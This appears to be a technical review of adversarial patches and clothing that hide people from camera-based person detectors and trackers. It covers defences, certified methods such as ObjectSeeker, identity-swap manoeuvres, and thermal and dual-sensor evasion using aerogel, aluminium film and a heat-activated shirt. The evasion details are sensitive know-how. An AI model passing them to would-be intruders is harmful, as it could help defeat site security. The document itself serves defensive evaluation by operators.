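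Results can differ greatly depending on whether the attack is computed against the defence as well as the detector. In their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues used patterns computed against the detector alone, and the LGS filter raised the AP of Faster R-CNN from 46 to 81. Li and colleagues attacked the same type of detector with a patch computed against both the detector and LGS. AP was then 24, compared with 37 for the undefended detector facing a patch computed against it, so the detector did worse with the filter than without it.

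A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is strong, because the attack may have been weak. In a smaller adaptive test, Zheng and colleagues found that SAC was easy to bypass and that PAD held up well. But they could not compute a gradient through the large segmentation model that PAD relies on, so they only made the patch blend in with its surroundings. Someone who finds a better substitute for the gradient may get a different result. Zheng and colleagues also argue that filters such as Jedi resist adaptive attacks because a patch with low entropy loses its power. That may hold for patches, but clothes designed without Jedi in mind hid their wearers from it in 79% to 97% of frames.

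Operators can rarely run such attacks themselves, but they can ask the supplier how many different adaptive attacks were tried, who designed them, whether the attackers had the defence's code, and how much of the body the pattern covered. If the supplier has tested only patterns downloaded from published papers, the result is evidence only about evaders who also download their patterns.

### Defences that faced adaptive attacks

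Two newer defences have done better under adaptive attack. PBCAT, by Li and colleagues, is adversarial training that combines patches with faint noise. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts a new filter in front of an adversarially trained detector. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN in digital tests, with the attack adapted to each defence.

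| Defence | 2019 patch | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial training with faint changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Spectral filter and adversarial training | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Everything without adversarial training is close to useless against clothing attacks. The two defences in the last two rows are an advance, but their AP of 55 to 70 under attack is still far below the roughly 95 they reach on ordinary photographs.

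PBCAT places a square at a random position on about half of the objects in each training picture. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones, uses the gradient to find the half that affect the detector's error most, and changes only those, by up to a quarter of the brightness range. It then adds faint noise to the whole picture. Training on patches alone did not help, with an AP of 35.4 against the 2019 patch and 1.6 against AdvTexture. In a version with 16 small squares, doubling the edge of the full square lowered AP against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6, perhaps because such a large pattern destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

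Ordinary accuracy on photographs of people fell by less than one point. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the version with faint changes only.

The spectral filter of Zhang and colleagues splits a greyscale copy of the picture into fine and coarse detail. For each block of 2 × 2 pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, it calculates three differences:

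½(b + d − a − c), ½(c + d − a − b), ½(a + d − b − c)

In a block with vertical stripes of 0.8 and 0.2, the first difference is −0.6 and the other two are 0. The filter combines the three differences into one strength, here 0.6, averages it with the strengths of neighbouring blocks, and blurs the area if the average exceeds 0.17. It then repeats the calculation on smaller copies, each half the size of the last, to catch coarser patterns. Because a pattern looks finer from farther away, the software runs the detector on four versions of the picture, filtered to different depths, and merges the boxes.

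Zhang and colleagues tested the filter against three adaptive attacks using the 2019 type of patch. With a normally trained detector, two of the attacks left AP at about 72. The third kept the pattern's contrast below the filter's limit and reduced AP to 58.8, so testing only the first two would have overrated the filter by about 13 points. With an adversarially trained detector behind the filter, AP was at least 88.0 under all three attacks.

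They argue that the two parts cover each other's gaps, because any pattern weak enough to pass the filter must be a faint change, and adversarial training handles faint changes. But they prove only the converse, that a faint change produces weak differences. A broad area of a single colour can differ strongly from the cloth it replaces and still produce differences only at its edges. The combination did worst against AdvCaT, an attack that uses large single-coloured blotches. On another detector, FCOS, AP against AdvCaT was only 31.8.

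The full filter increased the time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds, so a graphics card that handled 44 frames a second would handle about 18. A version that filters each picture to one depth took 23.3 milliseconds and reached an AP of 78.9 against the 2019 patch.

Both defences are harder to use with YOLO detectors, which many of the studies in earlier sections attacked. Adversarial training of a detector works best if its feature extractor has already been adversarially trained, and Li and colleagues found no ready-made extractor of this kind for YOLO. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave YOLOv8 a different feature extractor. The modified detector had an AP of only 66 on clean photographs, compared with 96 for Faster R-CNN. Their filter then raised its average AP under attack from 47.7 to 57.8. They present this as a lead of 10 points over earlier defences, but in their own results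 the older LGS filter reached 53.1 on the same detector.

Evidence from real clothes is more limited. Both teams used videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes whose patterns had been computed without knowledge of the new defences. Li and colleagues report that PBCAT found the wearers in most frames. Zhang and colleagues tested 192 frames of each kind of clothing and measured an AP of 100 for their combination. But adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100, and tailored clothes beat that defence in 76.56% of frames. Li and colleagues consider digital tests sufficient because patterns usually lose strength in print. The nine-defence study gives a reason to doubt this, because Jedi had the highest AP of the nine against the joint set in the digital test, yet the real clothes beat it in 87.5% of frames.

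Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote both defence papers, the study of nine defences, and the papers that introduced AdvTexture and AdvCaT. His group knows these attacks very well, which makes the tests demanding, but a team with no stake in the defences might think of attacks that his group has not.

Better training data also helps the filters that find patches. When Zheng and colleagues retrained one such filter, SAC, on their own collection of patches, its AP against a type of patch missing from that collection rose from 4 to 71. Across the filters they retrained, the average gain was 15 points. These tests used fixed patches, so they don't show how long the gain would last against an attacker who has the retrained filter. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested repeated attacks on YOLOv10, computing new patches against each hardened version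 and then training the detector on them. Later versions of the detector were more robust, but later patches were also stronger, and training never fully restored the detector's accuracy against the next round of patches.

### Do newer kinds of model resist better?

Most published patterns target convolutional networks, but many recent detectors use transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets every part of the picture influence every other. Older attacks work poorly against them, as Winter and colleagues found with DINO. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) also notes this and presents an attack on the attention mechanism itself. The attack makes faint changes to the image file that cause detection to collapse.

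Patches computed directly on transformer detectors give mixed results. DN-DETR had an AP of 2.4 against the 2019 type of patch, compared with 37.3 for Faster R-CNN. Deformable DETR had the lowest undefended AP of the eleven detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested, at 4.6. But the more recent RF-DETR kept an AP of 72.7 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and 89.2 with their filter. Defences don't automatically carry over either. PBCAT raised DN-DETR's AP to 56.8 against AdvCaT but only to 16.8 against AdvTexture.

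A transformer therefore gives some protection against an evader who has only an older public model, but possibly none against one who has the detector's weights. Operators should ask for results on the exact model, since one transformer had an AP of 2.4 and another 72.7.

Open-vocabulary detectors find whatever object a text request names, and there is much less evidence about them. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, a lower threshold would largely have protected one such detector, GDINO-Tiny. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes how an attacker who adapts such a detector for a customer can train it to ignore any object that carries a chosen mark. The detector works normally on everything else, so an operator who buys an adapted model has to trust whoever adapted it.

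A vision-language model could provide a second check on the pictures. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) proposes comparing parts of a picture with a database of known patches and giving the closest matches to such a model, which is used to determine whether the picture contains a patch. The experiments used small square patches and image classifiers, so they don't show whether the method would recognise a patterned coat in a car park.

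Vision-language models also have weaknesses. The small ones that Liang and colleagues attacked often drew a box in the wrong place. Patches can also mislead related models that control robots, and *Detect and Suppress* (2026) notes that blurring or compressing the picture gives them only limited protection. A pattern that fools both a detector and a very different second model is probably harder to compute, but the joint set of clothes suggests it may be possible.

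If the second model only checks the detector's alerts, it can remove false alarms but can't find anyone the detector missed. To find those people, the warehouse would also have to send it frames in which the detector found nobody. One frame from each of the twelve colour cameras every ten seconds makes 72 pictures a minute, and someone who crosses a camera's view in eight seconds could still appear in none of them.

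## Guarantees against patches of limited size

A filter or a hardened detector may work only until someone designs a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the result, wherever the evader puts it and whatever it shows. The proof holds even if the evader has the model's weights and knows the defence. As *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Within those limits, the operator would therefore never have to repair the defence after a new pattern appears.

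### Masking for classifiers

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, protect image classifiers by covering part of the picture. A patch can't affect the answer if a mask hides all of it. The software doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries a fixed set of masks, at least one of which must hide the whole patch. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions per side, the step s between masks and the mask width m are

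s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch and six positions, s is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and m is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, the last one shifted so that it ends at the edge. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks.

The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63. A patch that starts at pixel 32 just fits under it, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second mask. If the masks were one pixel narrower, neither would fully cover the patch that starts at pixel 32.

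The software still has to choose which label to return. Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a picture of a woman "bench". Of the 36 masked pictures, 33 are still labelled "bench". Two are labelled "person" because the mask hides the patch, and one is labelled "dog" because the mask hides only half of it. The software takes each picture whose label differs from the majority and applies all 36 masks again on top of the first. In the "dog" picture, one of the second masks hides the patch and the label changes to "person", so the software discards "dog". In a "person" picture, the first mask already hides the patch, so all 36 labels are "person" and the software returns that label.

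This procedure always gives the right answer if the classifier labels the patch-free picture correctly under every pair of masks. Because some mask always hides the patch, a wrong answer can then never be unanimous in either round, and the right answer always survives the second round. To certify a picture, testers check 630 pairs of masks and 36 single masks, without having to compute any patches.

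Checking these guarantees requires a patch-free picture and its correct label. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of labelled test pictures that pass the check, and a guard can't use it to determine whether a particular live frame is safe. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this gap by certifying pictures that already carry a patch. One of its measures is the number of patched pictures that fool the underlying classifier but that the defence both labels correctly and certifies.

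On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the best version of PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary pictures, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. It certified 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, while the best earlier defence certified 26.0%. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture. The operator has to choose the patch size in advance. Choosing too large a size reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly, but the guarantee does not hold if the real patch is larger than the chosen size.

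The defence took 672 milliseconds per picture. With fewer, larger masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified only 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce computation by allowing the masks to be applied partway through the network instead of to the picture.

Later defences for classifiers build on this method. *CertMask*, from 2025, needs only one round of masking, so its computation grows with the number of masks rather than the square of that number. *PatchDEMUX* extends certification to pictures with several labels, which is closer to surveillance, where one frame may show a person, a car and a dog.

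Other researchers guarantee only a warning that a patch may be present, as in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025). A warning is easier to guarantee, but by less than one might expect. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, an older defence that only warns certified 74.3% of ImageNet pictures, but only about 60% when they set it to keep its ordinary accuracy near 84%.

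### DetectorGuard: a box or an alert

A detector has to find an unknown number of objects, so a guarantee about a single label is not enough. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first certified defence against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates only whether each part of the picture contains an object. Each of that network's outputs depends on an area of 33 × 33 pixels, so a patch can corrupt only the outputs near it. The outputs form a 48 × 48 grid and are 8 pixels apart, so a 32-pixel patch can affect at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 of them in each direction.

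If the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. A certified object is guaranteed to get either a box or an alert, though the box may have the wrong class. This could suit a site where a guard can look at the picture. With a second graphics card, the whole system took 54.2 milliseconds per picture, compared with 54.0 for the detector alone. On one card, it took about twice as long.

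The drawback is false alerts, which DetectorGuard raised on 0.1% to 5.2% of ordinary pictures in later tests, depending on the detector and the type of scene. If the warehouse's twelve colour cameras each send one frame a second, they produce about 346,000 pictures in an eight-hour night. Even at 0.1%, the guard would get about 350 false alerts a night.

### ObjectSeeker: finding a person from what is left

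*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and hides everything on one side of one line at a time. An ordinary detector then searches all 120 masked pictures and the original. If a woman wears a patch on her chest, a line just below it can hide her upper body and leave her legs in view, and a line just above it can leave her head in view. The defence works if the detector recognises her from either part. Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker needs an estimate of the patch's size only for the certification test.

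The software then merges the boxes from all these pictures. It discards a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the original picture. An evader might try to exploit this rule with a pattern that creates a false "person" box in the original picture, so that the software discards the correct box from a masked picture.

The proof shows why this fails. Suppose the woman's true box has 20,000 pixels, and the detector draws a box of 8,000 pixels around her legs, 1,000 of them outside the true box. The false box can displace the leg box only if it covers more than 4,800 of the leg box's pixels. At most 1,000 of those lie outside the true box, so the false box must also cover more than 3,800 pixels, or 19%, of the true box. A "person" box therefore always overlaps the true one, whether or not the false box displaces the leg box.

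Certified recall is the share of all objects for which the proof succeeds at every patch position in a stated group. The table gives results for the detector YOLOR and one square patch covering 1% of the picture. VOC and COCO contain everyday scenes with 20 and 80 object classes respectively, and KITTI contains street scenes with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

| | VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
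| AP, no defence | 94.3 | 70.3 | 93.2 |
| AP, ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 69.3 | 92.9 |
| Certified recall, patch far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Certified recall, patch close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% | 48.9% |
| Certified recall, patch on the object | 18.0% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| DetectorGuard, patch on the object | 12.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

"Far" means more than a tenth of the picture's width and height away. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector found 80% of the objects in ordinary VOC and KITTI pictures and 60% of those in COCO. The 82.3% can exceed 80% because a certificate requires only that a box overlap the object, while ordinary recall requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

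A patch on a shirt is on the object, so the most relevant figures for evasion are those for patches on the object, which are the lowest. Neither paper gives a separate figure for people. On KITTI, the dataset closest to street-camera footage, ObjectSeeker certified only about one object in ten. Results by class would probably vary with object size, since Xiang and Mittal found higher certified recall for classes with larger objects.

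With a certified recall of 10.3%, evaders may still succeed less often than nine times out of ten, because an object fails the test if the proof breaks down at even one patch position, and the proof allows for colours that no printer can produce. The 47.2% of objects in COCO that are smaller than the patch are also impossible to certify, because the patch can cover them completely.

However, the standard for success is low, because a box can count even if it covers little of the object. When Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall over increasingly strict requirements for how much of the object the box must cover, the VOC figure for a patch on the object fell from 18.0% to 4.35%. The low standard is enough for the warehouse, where any "person" box inside the fence triggers an alert.

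ObjectSeeker needs far more computing than DetectorGuard because it runs the detector 121 times per picture. With ten lines in each direction, smaller pictures and eight graphics cards, it took 40 milliseconds per picture. At that speed, it could process two frames a second from each of the warehouse's twelve colour cameras. Shrinking the pictures to 640 pixels hardly changed the certified recall, but shrinking them to 320 reduced it from about 58% to 41%.

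Certified detectors seem to have advanced less than certified classifiers. Zheng and colleagues' August 2025 comparison of defences for detectors included only two certified ones, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker.

### Evaders who exceed the limits

The limit on patch size is a share of the picture's area. In a picture of 640 × 640 pixels, 1% is a square 64 pixels wide. The 40 cm patch from 2019 is 47 pixels wide on a person who is 200 pixels high, which is within the limit. The patch exceeds the limit once the person is close enough to be more than 272 pixels high. A certificate for a 1% patch may therefore cover a person at the far end of a yard but not the same person near the camera.

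Adversarial clothing covers much more of the body than a patch does, so it leaves little for the detector to recognise. To hide a patterned shirt and trousers, ObjectSeeker has to mask everything below a line at or above the collar. On a person 200 pixels high, the head is about 25 pixels high, and the lines are 21 pixels apart. In the worst case, the nearest usable line leaves only about 5 pixels of the head in view, and a patterned hood could cover those too.

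An evader can also wear several patches. ObjectSeeker can handle two by combining its masks in pairs, but even a reduced set of 40 masks gives 820 combinations to run. In a trial on 200 VOC pictures with two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 5.1% for patches on the object. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions.

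The limit of one patch also applies to the whole picture, not to each person. Two thieves who each wear one patch exceed it, so the guarantee no longer applies. *DisPatch* (2025) tested ObjectSeeker on a standard set of photographs of people, most of which contained several patches, and found that ObjectSeeker's performance dropped significantly. The defence can still help, because masking everything above a line below both thieves' patches might leave their legs in view.

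The guarantee also excludes evaders who use no pattern, like the Marines who somersaulted or hid under a box. The proof starts from what the detector can recognise in a picture without a patch, so it doesn't cover a crawling thief whom the detector would miss anyway. The passing thief in the warehouse's threat model can therefore still use every trick he had before.

### Where a guarantee still helps

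The guarantee is strongest when the patch is not on the person. An accomplice could hang a printed banner on the fence during the day to make the detector miss people elsewhere in the picture at night. ObjectSeeker certified 59% of VOC objects and 82% of KITTI objects against a distant patch. The VOC figure barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the picture. The same protection would cover a pattern on a parked van, if the van is the only patterned object in view.

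ObjectSeeker can also help with recorded video, where speed matters less. After a theft, the operator could run it on the night's recordings to look for people the live system missed. Xiang and colleagues suggest this use for security footage, and for live systems they suggest checking only some of the frames.

Certification is useful as a test even if the operator never installs the defence. ObjectSeeker's code is public, so a supplier could run it on a few hundred labelled pictures from the site's own cameras and report certified recall for people only. This needs no printed clothes, and a weak attack by the testers can't inflate the result. A supplier who advertises a "certified" detector should be able to state the patch size, the number of patches, their positions, and how much of the person the detector's box has to cover.

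## Combining frames, cameras and sensors

A thief who crosses the loading yard has to evade detection in many frames, and perhaps on two kinds of camera. The benefit of these extra chances to the operator depends on the alert rule, and on whether a miss in one frame or sensor makes a miss in another more likely.

### Sixty chances to detect one person

Suppose someone in patterned clothes is in view for 60 frames, and the detector has a 5% chance of finding them in each frame. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing them in all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A system that raises an alert after a single detection, like the one at the warehouse, would therefore catch about 95% of such people, even though the pattern has an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% per frame.

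Many systems wait for several detections in a row before raising an alert, because false boxes often disappear after a frame or two. If a system needs three in a row across 60 frames, the run can start in any of 58 frames. With a 5% chance of detection in each frame, the chance of a run from any given start is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so the chance of an alert is at most 58 × 0.0125%, or about 0.7%. The same system would catch nearly everyone if it needed only one detection. A much weaker pattern would also help an evader, since someone the detector finds in 25% of frames would still get past the three-detection rule about half the time.

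Real frames are not independent, because the person hardly moves from one to the next. The table shows how often each rule would raise an alert in four cases, all with the same 5% average.

| How the detections are spread | Alert after one detection | Alert after three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 95% | 0.7% |
| Frames have the same result in groups of ten | 26% | 26% |
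| The pattern works, or fails, for a whole crossing | 5% | 5% |
| The pattern fails in three successive frames of each crossing, as the person turns | 100% | 100% |

The per-frame ASR is 95% in every row, so an operator can't use it to work out how many people would get through. Requiring three detections in a row never catches more people than requiring one, because any run of three includes at least one detection.

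Counting detections over a longer period is often a better compromise. If frames are independent, requiring any three detections among the 60 would catch 58% of crossings. If one picture in 10,000 contains a random false box and each colour camera supplies one frame a second, alerting after one detection would give the warehouse about 35 false alerts a night. Requiring three detections within 60 frames from the same camera would reduce that to less than one in a thousand nights. Neither of the stricter rules prevents false alerts with a lasting cause, such as a poster.

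### How a tracker links boxes, and how a pattern can break the link

Most trackers use tracking by detection. A detector draws a box around each person in each frame, and separate software links the boxes into paths, giving each path an identity number. A Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from earlier frames, predicts where each person's box will be next. A matching step then pairs the new boxes with the predicted ones to maximize their total overlap. Some trackers also compare people's appearance.

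*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied trackers for self-driving cars. At 30 frames a second, the settings it used start a track after 6 detections in a row and delete it after 60 frames without one. The first setting helps an evader who arrives already hidden from the detector, but the second helps the operator against someone the system is already following. If frames were independent, a pattern with an attack success rate of 98% would work for 60 frames in a row only 30% of the time. A camera that detects a gang before it puts on patterned clothes at the fence therefore gives the operator an advantage.

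An attack can disrupt a tracked path without hiding anyone for long. Jia and colleagues erased a car's box and created a false one slightly to the side, which gave the Kalman filter a wrong speed and made the path drift away. In digital tests on 20 driving videos, this nearly always worked when they attacked three frames, while only erasing the box worked at most 25% of the time. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) presented a digital attack that switches pedestrians' identities.

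*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with a 50 cm square board printed with a computed pattern. The detector draws an extra "person" box for the board. This box overlaps the carrier's own, and the tracker can give the carrier's identity to the wrong one. In a demonstration, the carrier's identity changed within 30 frames. Plain white, plain black and photographic boards of the same size left it unchanged, so covering the body was not enough to cause the change. The boards with computed patterns worked only between 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera, generally within 15 degrees of facing it. The paper's success rates come only from digital tests.

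### Swapping identities by changing pace

An evader can confuse some trackers without carrying anything. If the evader suddenly changes pace beside a stranger, the tracker may transfer the evader's identity number to the stranger. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) studied this attack in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*.

Suppose an evader hurries up behind a stranger and stops. All the boxes are 40 pixels wide and equally high, so only the positions of their left edges matter:

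| | Predicted position | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Evader | 120 | 100 |
| Stranger | 112 | 118 |

If the tracker pairs each person with their own prediction, the overlaps (IoU) are 0.33 and 0.74, a total of 1.07. If it swaps the two people, the overlaps are 0.54 and 0.90, a total of 1.44. The tracker chooses the higher total and assigns the evader's identity to the stranger.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a rooftop camera above a terrace. The evader had no computer guidance and made 40 attempts with each of two manoeuvres, one starting behind the stranger and the other ahead. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts in which one person's identity passed to the other, followed by the rate for people whose paths crossed without an attack.

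| Tracker | Compares appearance | Similar clothes | Different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 30% / 8% | 32.5% / 6% |
| ByteTrack | No | 40% / 12% | 30% / 8% |
| OC-SORT | No | 27.5% / 6% | 32.5% / 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 45% / 14% | 22.5% / 10% |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 6.5% / 4% | 5% / 2% |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The choice of tracker made more difference than the clothes. StrongSORT's perfect result may be partly because the movement is hard for a person to time. In a simulation with two identical-looking walkers, routes computed to fool SORT also transferred identities in 84% of runs against StrongSORT. Comparing appearance doesn't always prevent errors either, since DeepSORT, which relies mainly on appearance, mixed up identities in 22.5% to 40% of ordinary crossings and 50% to 75% of attacks.

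A swap would not help a thief at the warehouse, where any person inside the fence triggers an alert. In a station, the software may recognise a face once and then follow that person's path. After a swap, staff could be following a stranger. A system that alerts staff when someone stays too long might also restart its count. Operators of such systems should check the face again after two paths cross. Wang and colleagues also suggest adding depth information from a second camera or a laser scanner, which would help separate people whose boxes overlap.

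### Why printed colour doesn't fool a thermal camera

A colour camera records the light that clothes reflect, while a thermal camera records the heat they radiate, which depends on the surface's temperature and how readily the material radiates heat. Ink usually changes neither by much, so a brightly patterned shirt looks plain in a thermal image.

Sunlight is an exception because black surfaces absorb about 90% of it and white ones about 20%, so a pattern in the sun can become a pattern of warm and cool areas. Long, Jiang and colleagues used this in *CDUPatch* (2025) to design printed boards for vehicle roofs that work on both kinds of camera. The effect needs sunlight, so it would not help a thief at the warehouse at night.

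Evaders can instead use materials that block heat. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) found that patterned insulation worked better than full insulation. Fully insulated clothing lowered a detector's average precision (AP) by 22.8%, a random pattern of insulation by 28.3%, and a pattern computed to fool the detector by 64.6%. Full insulation may be less effective because a uniformly cool body still has the outline of a person.

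*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* tested an ordinary sun coat with 36 squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, hidden inside. Researchers filmed eight volunteers from all sides at 3 to 7 metres. The ASR was 80% indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% for randomly placed squares and 7% and 8% for ordinary clothes. The threshold was again a demanding 0.7. The coat looks normal to a guard, but it works less well above about 30 °C, when the squares become almost as warm as the body. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) describes a related attack with hot and cold blocks hidden in clothing.

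### Patterns for both kinds of camera

An evader who faces a colour camera and a thermal camera has to fool both at once. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, used the shape of a patch, which both cameras can record. They cut aerogel, which appears white in the colour image and cold in the thermal image, into computed shapes and attached them to a person's clothes.

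An attack counted as a success only when both detectors missed the person. At 4 metres, this happened in 73.5% of frames from the front, 67% at an angle of 15 degrees and 46.5% at 30 degrees. Outdoors, it happened in 57%. In a digital test, simple shapes such as circles and squares succeeded in only about 5% of pictures on average, so the computed shape mattered. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) instead puts a cold patch behind a printed poster.

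Later researchers extended the idea to whole outfits. Each small square of the clothes in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* is either printed fabric or covered with thin aluminium film, which appears cold to a thermal camera. In 5,220 pairs of pictures, one detector missed the wearers in 61.2% of colour pictures and another missed them in 64.4% of thermal ones. The same detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in 9.4% and 11.6% of pictures, and random patterns had almost no further effect.

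### Clothing that the wearer can switch on

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025) describes a black T-shirt with a hidden pattern. Its outer layer contains a dye that turns from black to transparent at about 30 °C. Beneath it are the printed pattern, a heating pad about 1 mm thick and the shirt fabric. When the wearer switches on the pad, the dye clears and reveals the print to colour cameras, while the shape of the warm pad appears to thermal cameras. The full pattern takes about 50 seconds to appear.

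Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings, but they illustrate the physical tests with pictures and give no counts. In digital tests, the attack success rate was 38% to 54% on one set of colour photographs and 80% to 89% on one set of thermal images, depending on the detector. Because the colour rates are well below 80%, the overall claim is hard to assess without counts from the physical tests. In the demonstrations, the shirt worked up to 30 metres away and at angles within 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, it still worked against thermal cameras but less well against colour ones.

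People can see the pattern once it appears. A wearer who switches off the heat can't hide it at once, because the dye turns black again only after it cools to about 3 °C below the temperature at which it turned clear. Hot weather might also reveal the pattern by accident.

### Either sensor, both sensors or learned fusion

An operator can combine two detectors by raising an alert if either finds someone, or only if both do. Suppose each detector finds 90% of ordinary people crossing the yard. A thief in printed clothes reduces this to 20% for the colour detector but does not affect the thermal one. A thief in clothes made for both sensors reduces it to 20% and 30%. Each detector also has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any minute. If the detectors fail independently, the results are:

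| | Alert if either detects | Alert only if both detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 99% | 81% |
| Thief in printed clothes | 92% | 18% |
| Thief in clothes made for both sensors | 44% | 6% |
| False alerts in an eight-hour night | about 10 | about one every three weeks |

The second rule spares the guard almost every false alert, but an evader has to beat only one sensor. A site that adds a thermal camera only to confirm alerts from its colour camera becomes easier to evade, since even people who aren't trying to evade it now have two chances to be missed. The rule also removes fewer false alerts than the table shows if the same thing triggers both sensors, as a fox can because it is both visible and warm.

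The third option is learned fusion, in which a network learns how to combine information from both pictures. It can merge the pictures (early fusion), features extracted from them (mid fusion) or two sets of detections (late fusion). Its false alarm and evasion rates can't be calculated from those of two separate detectors, because they depend on what the network has learned.

If a colour picture can overrule a thermal one, it can prevent false alarms but also hide a thief. Suppose a toy network adds one logit (the value before conversion to a score) from each picture and has a detection threshold of 0.5. A warm pipe gets +1 from the thermal picture and −3 from the colour picture. The total of −2 gives a score of 0.12, so the network correctly ignores the pipe. A thief gets +2.2 from the thermal picture, which alone would give a score of 0.90, but a printed pattern lowers the colour logit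 to −3. The total of −0.8 gives a score of 0.31, so the network misses the thief.

The tests of printed and aluminium clothing suggest that this danger is real. The ASR was 73.5% for early fusion, 76.5% for mid fusion and 79.2% for late fusion. The two separate detectors missed the wearer in 61.2% and 64.4% of cases. The paper's main results don't include how often both missed the same person at once, but it must have been between 25.6% (61.2 + 64.4 − 100) and 61.2% of cases. Alerting if either detected someone would therefore have missed fewer wearers than any of the three kinds of fusion, even in the worst case. Alerting only if both did would have missed between 64.4% and 100%.

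The comparison is somewhat unfair to fusion, because the fused detectors were different models and already missed 15% to 20% of people in ordinary clothes. Still, an operator who buys a fused detector should ask for a test in which the evader attacks only one sensor. They could also run a separate thermal detector beside it.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

If one sensor detects a person and the other doesn't, the mismatch may be a sign of an attack. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest monitoring for such mismatches, along with sudden identity switches and broken paths. With the rates in the example, mismatches occur for about 18% of ordinary people and 74% of thieves in printed clothes.

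This is not enough for an automatic alarm in a busy place. Among 1,000 ordinary people and one such thief, about 180 disagreements would involve innocent people, and fewer than one alert in 240 would point to the thief. A disagreement that lasts for many frames in good light would be more informative. In the dark, a colour camera often misses people whom a thermal camera detects, and a pillar may hide someone from only one of the cameras. The two cameras also need matching views and synchronised clocks, or the software may compare pictures of different people.

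The warehouse already alerts its guard when either detector finds a person, so the software only needs to add which detector missed the person and save both pictures. Repeated disagreements on clear, well-lit nights would be a reason to test the colour detector again. But when the thief wears clothes designed to evade both sensors, 56% of the time neither detector responds, so the software has no disagreement to record.

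A path that begins in the middle of the yard suggests that the detector missed someone earlier, because people normally enter through a gate or over the fence. The operator can look for such paths in recordings without buying another sensor.

### Other angles and sensors without a vision model

A second camera helps most when it captures something the first doesn't. The heated T-shirt worked within 35 degrees to either side, a span of 70 degrees, so it can't work against two cameras at once if they view the wearer from directions 90 degrees apart. Clothes that cover the whole body are harder to counter. The coat with the aerogel squares had an ASR above 77% from every angle tested. If two thermal cameras each miss its wearer in 77% of frames, both miss the wearer in 59% of frames when their errors are independent, and in up to 77% when they are not.

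Running a different detector on the second camera makes the two cameras' errors less alike, but an evader who knows both detectors can prepare for them. In digital tests of the printed and aluminium clothing, patterns computed against any one of the three fused detectors succeeded against the separate colour and thermal detectors in at most 1% of cases. A pattern computed against all of these systems together succeeded in 96% of cases. The operator therefore gains more from the second detector if outsiders can't find out which model it is.

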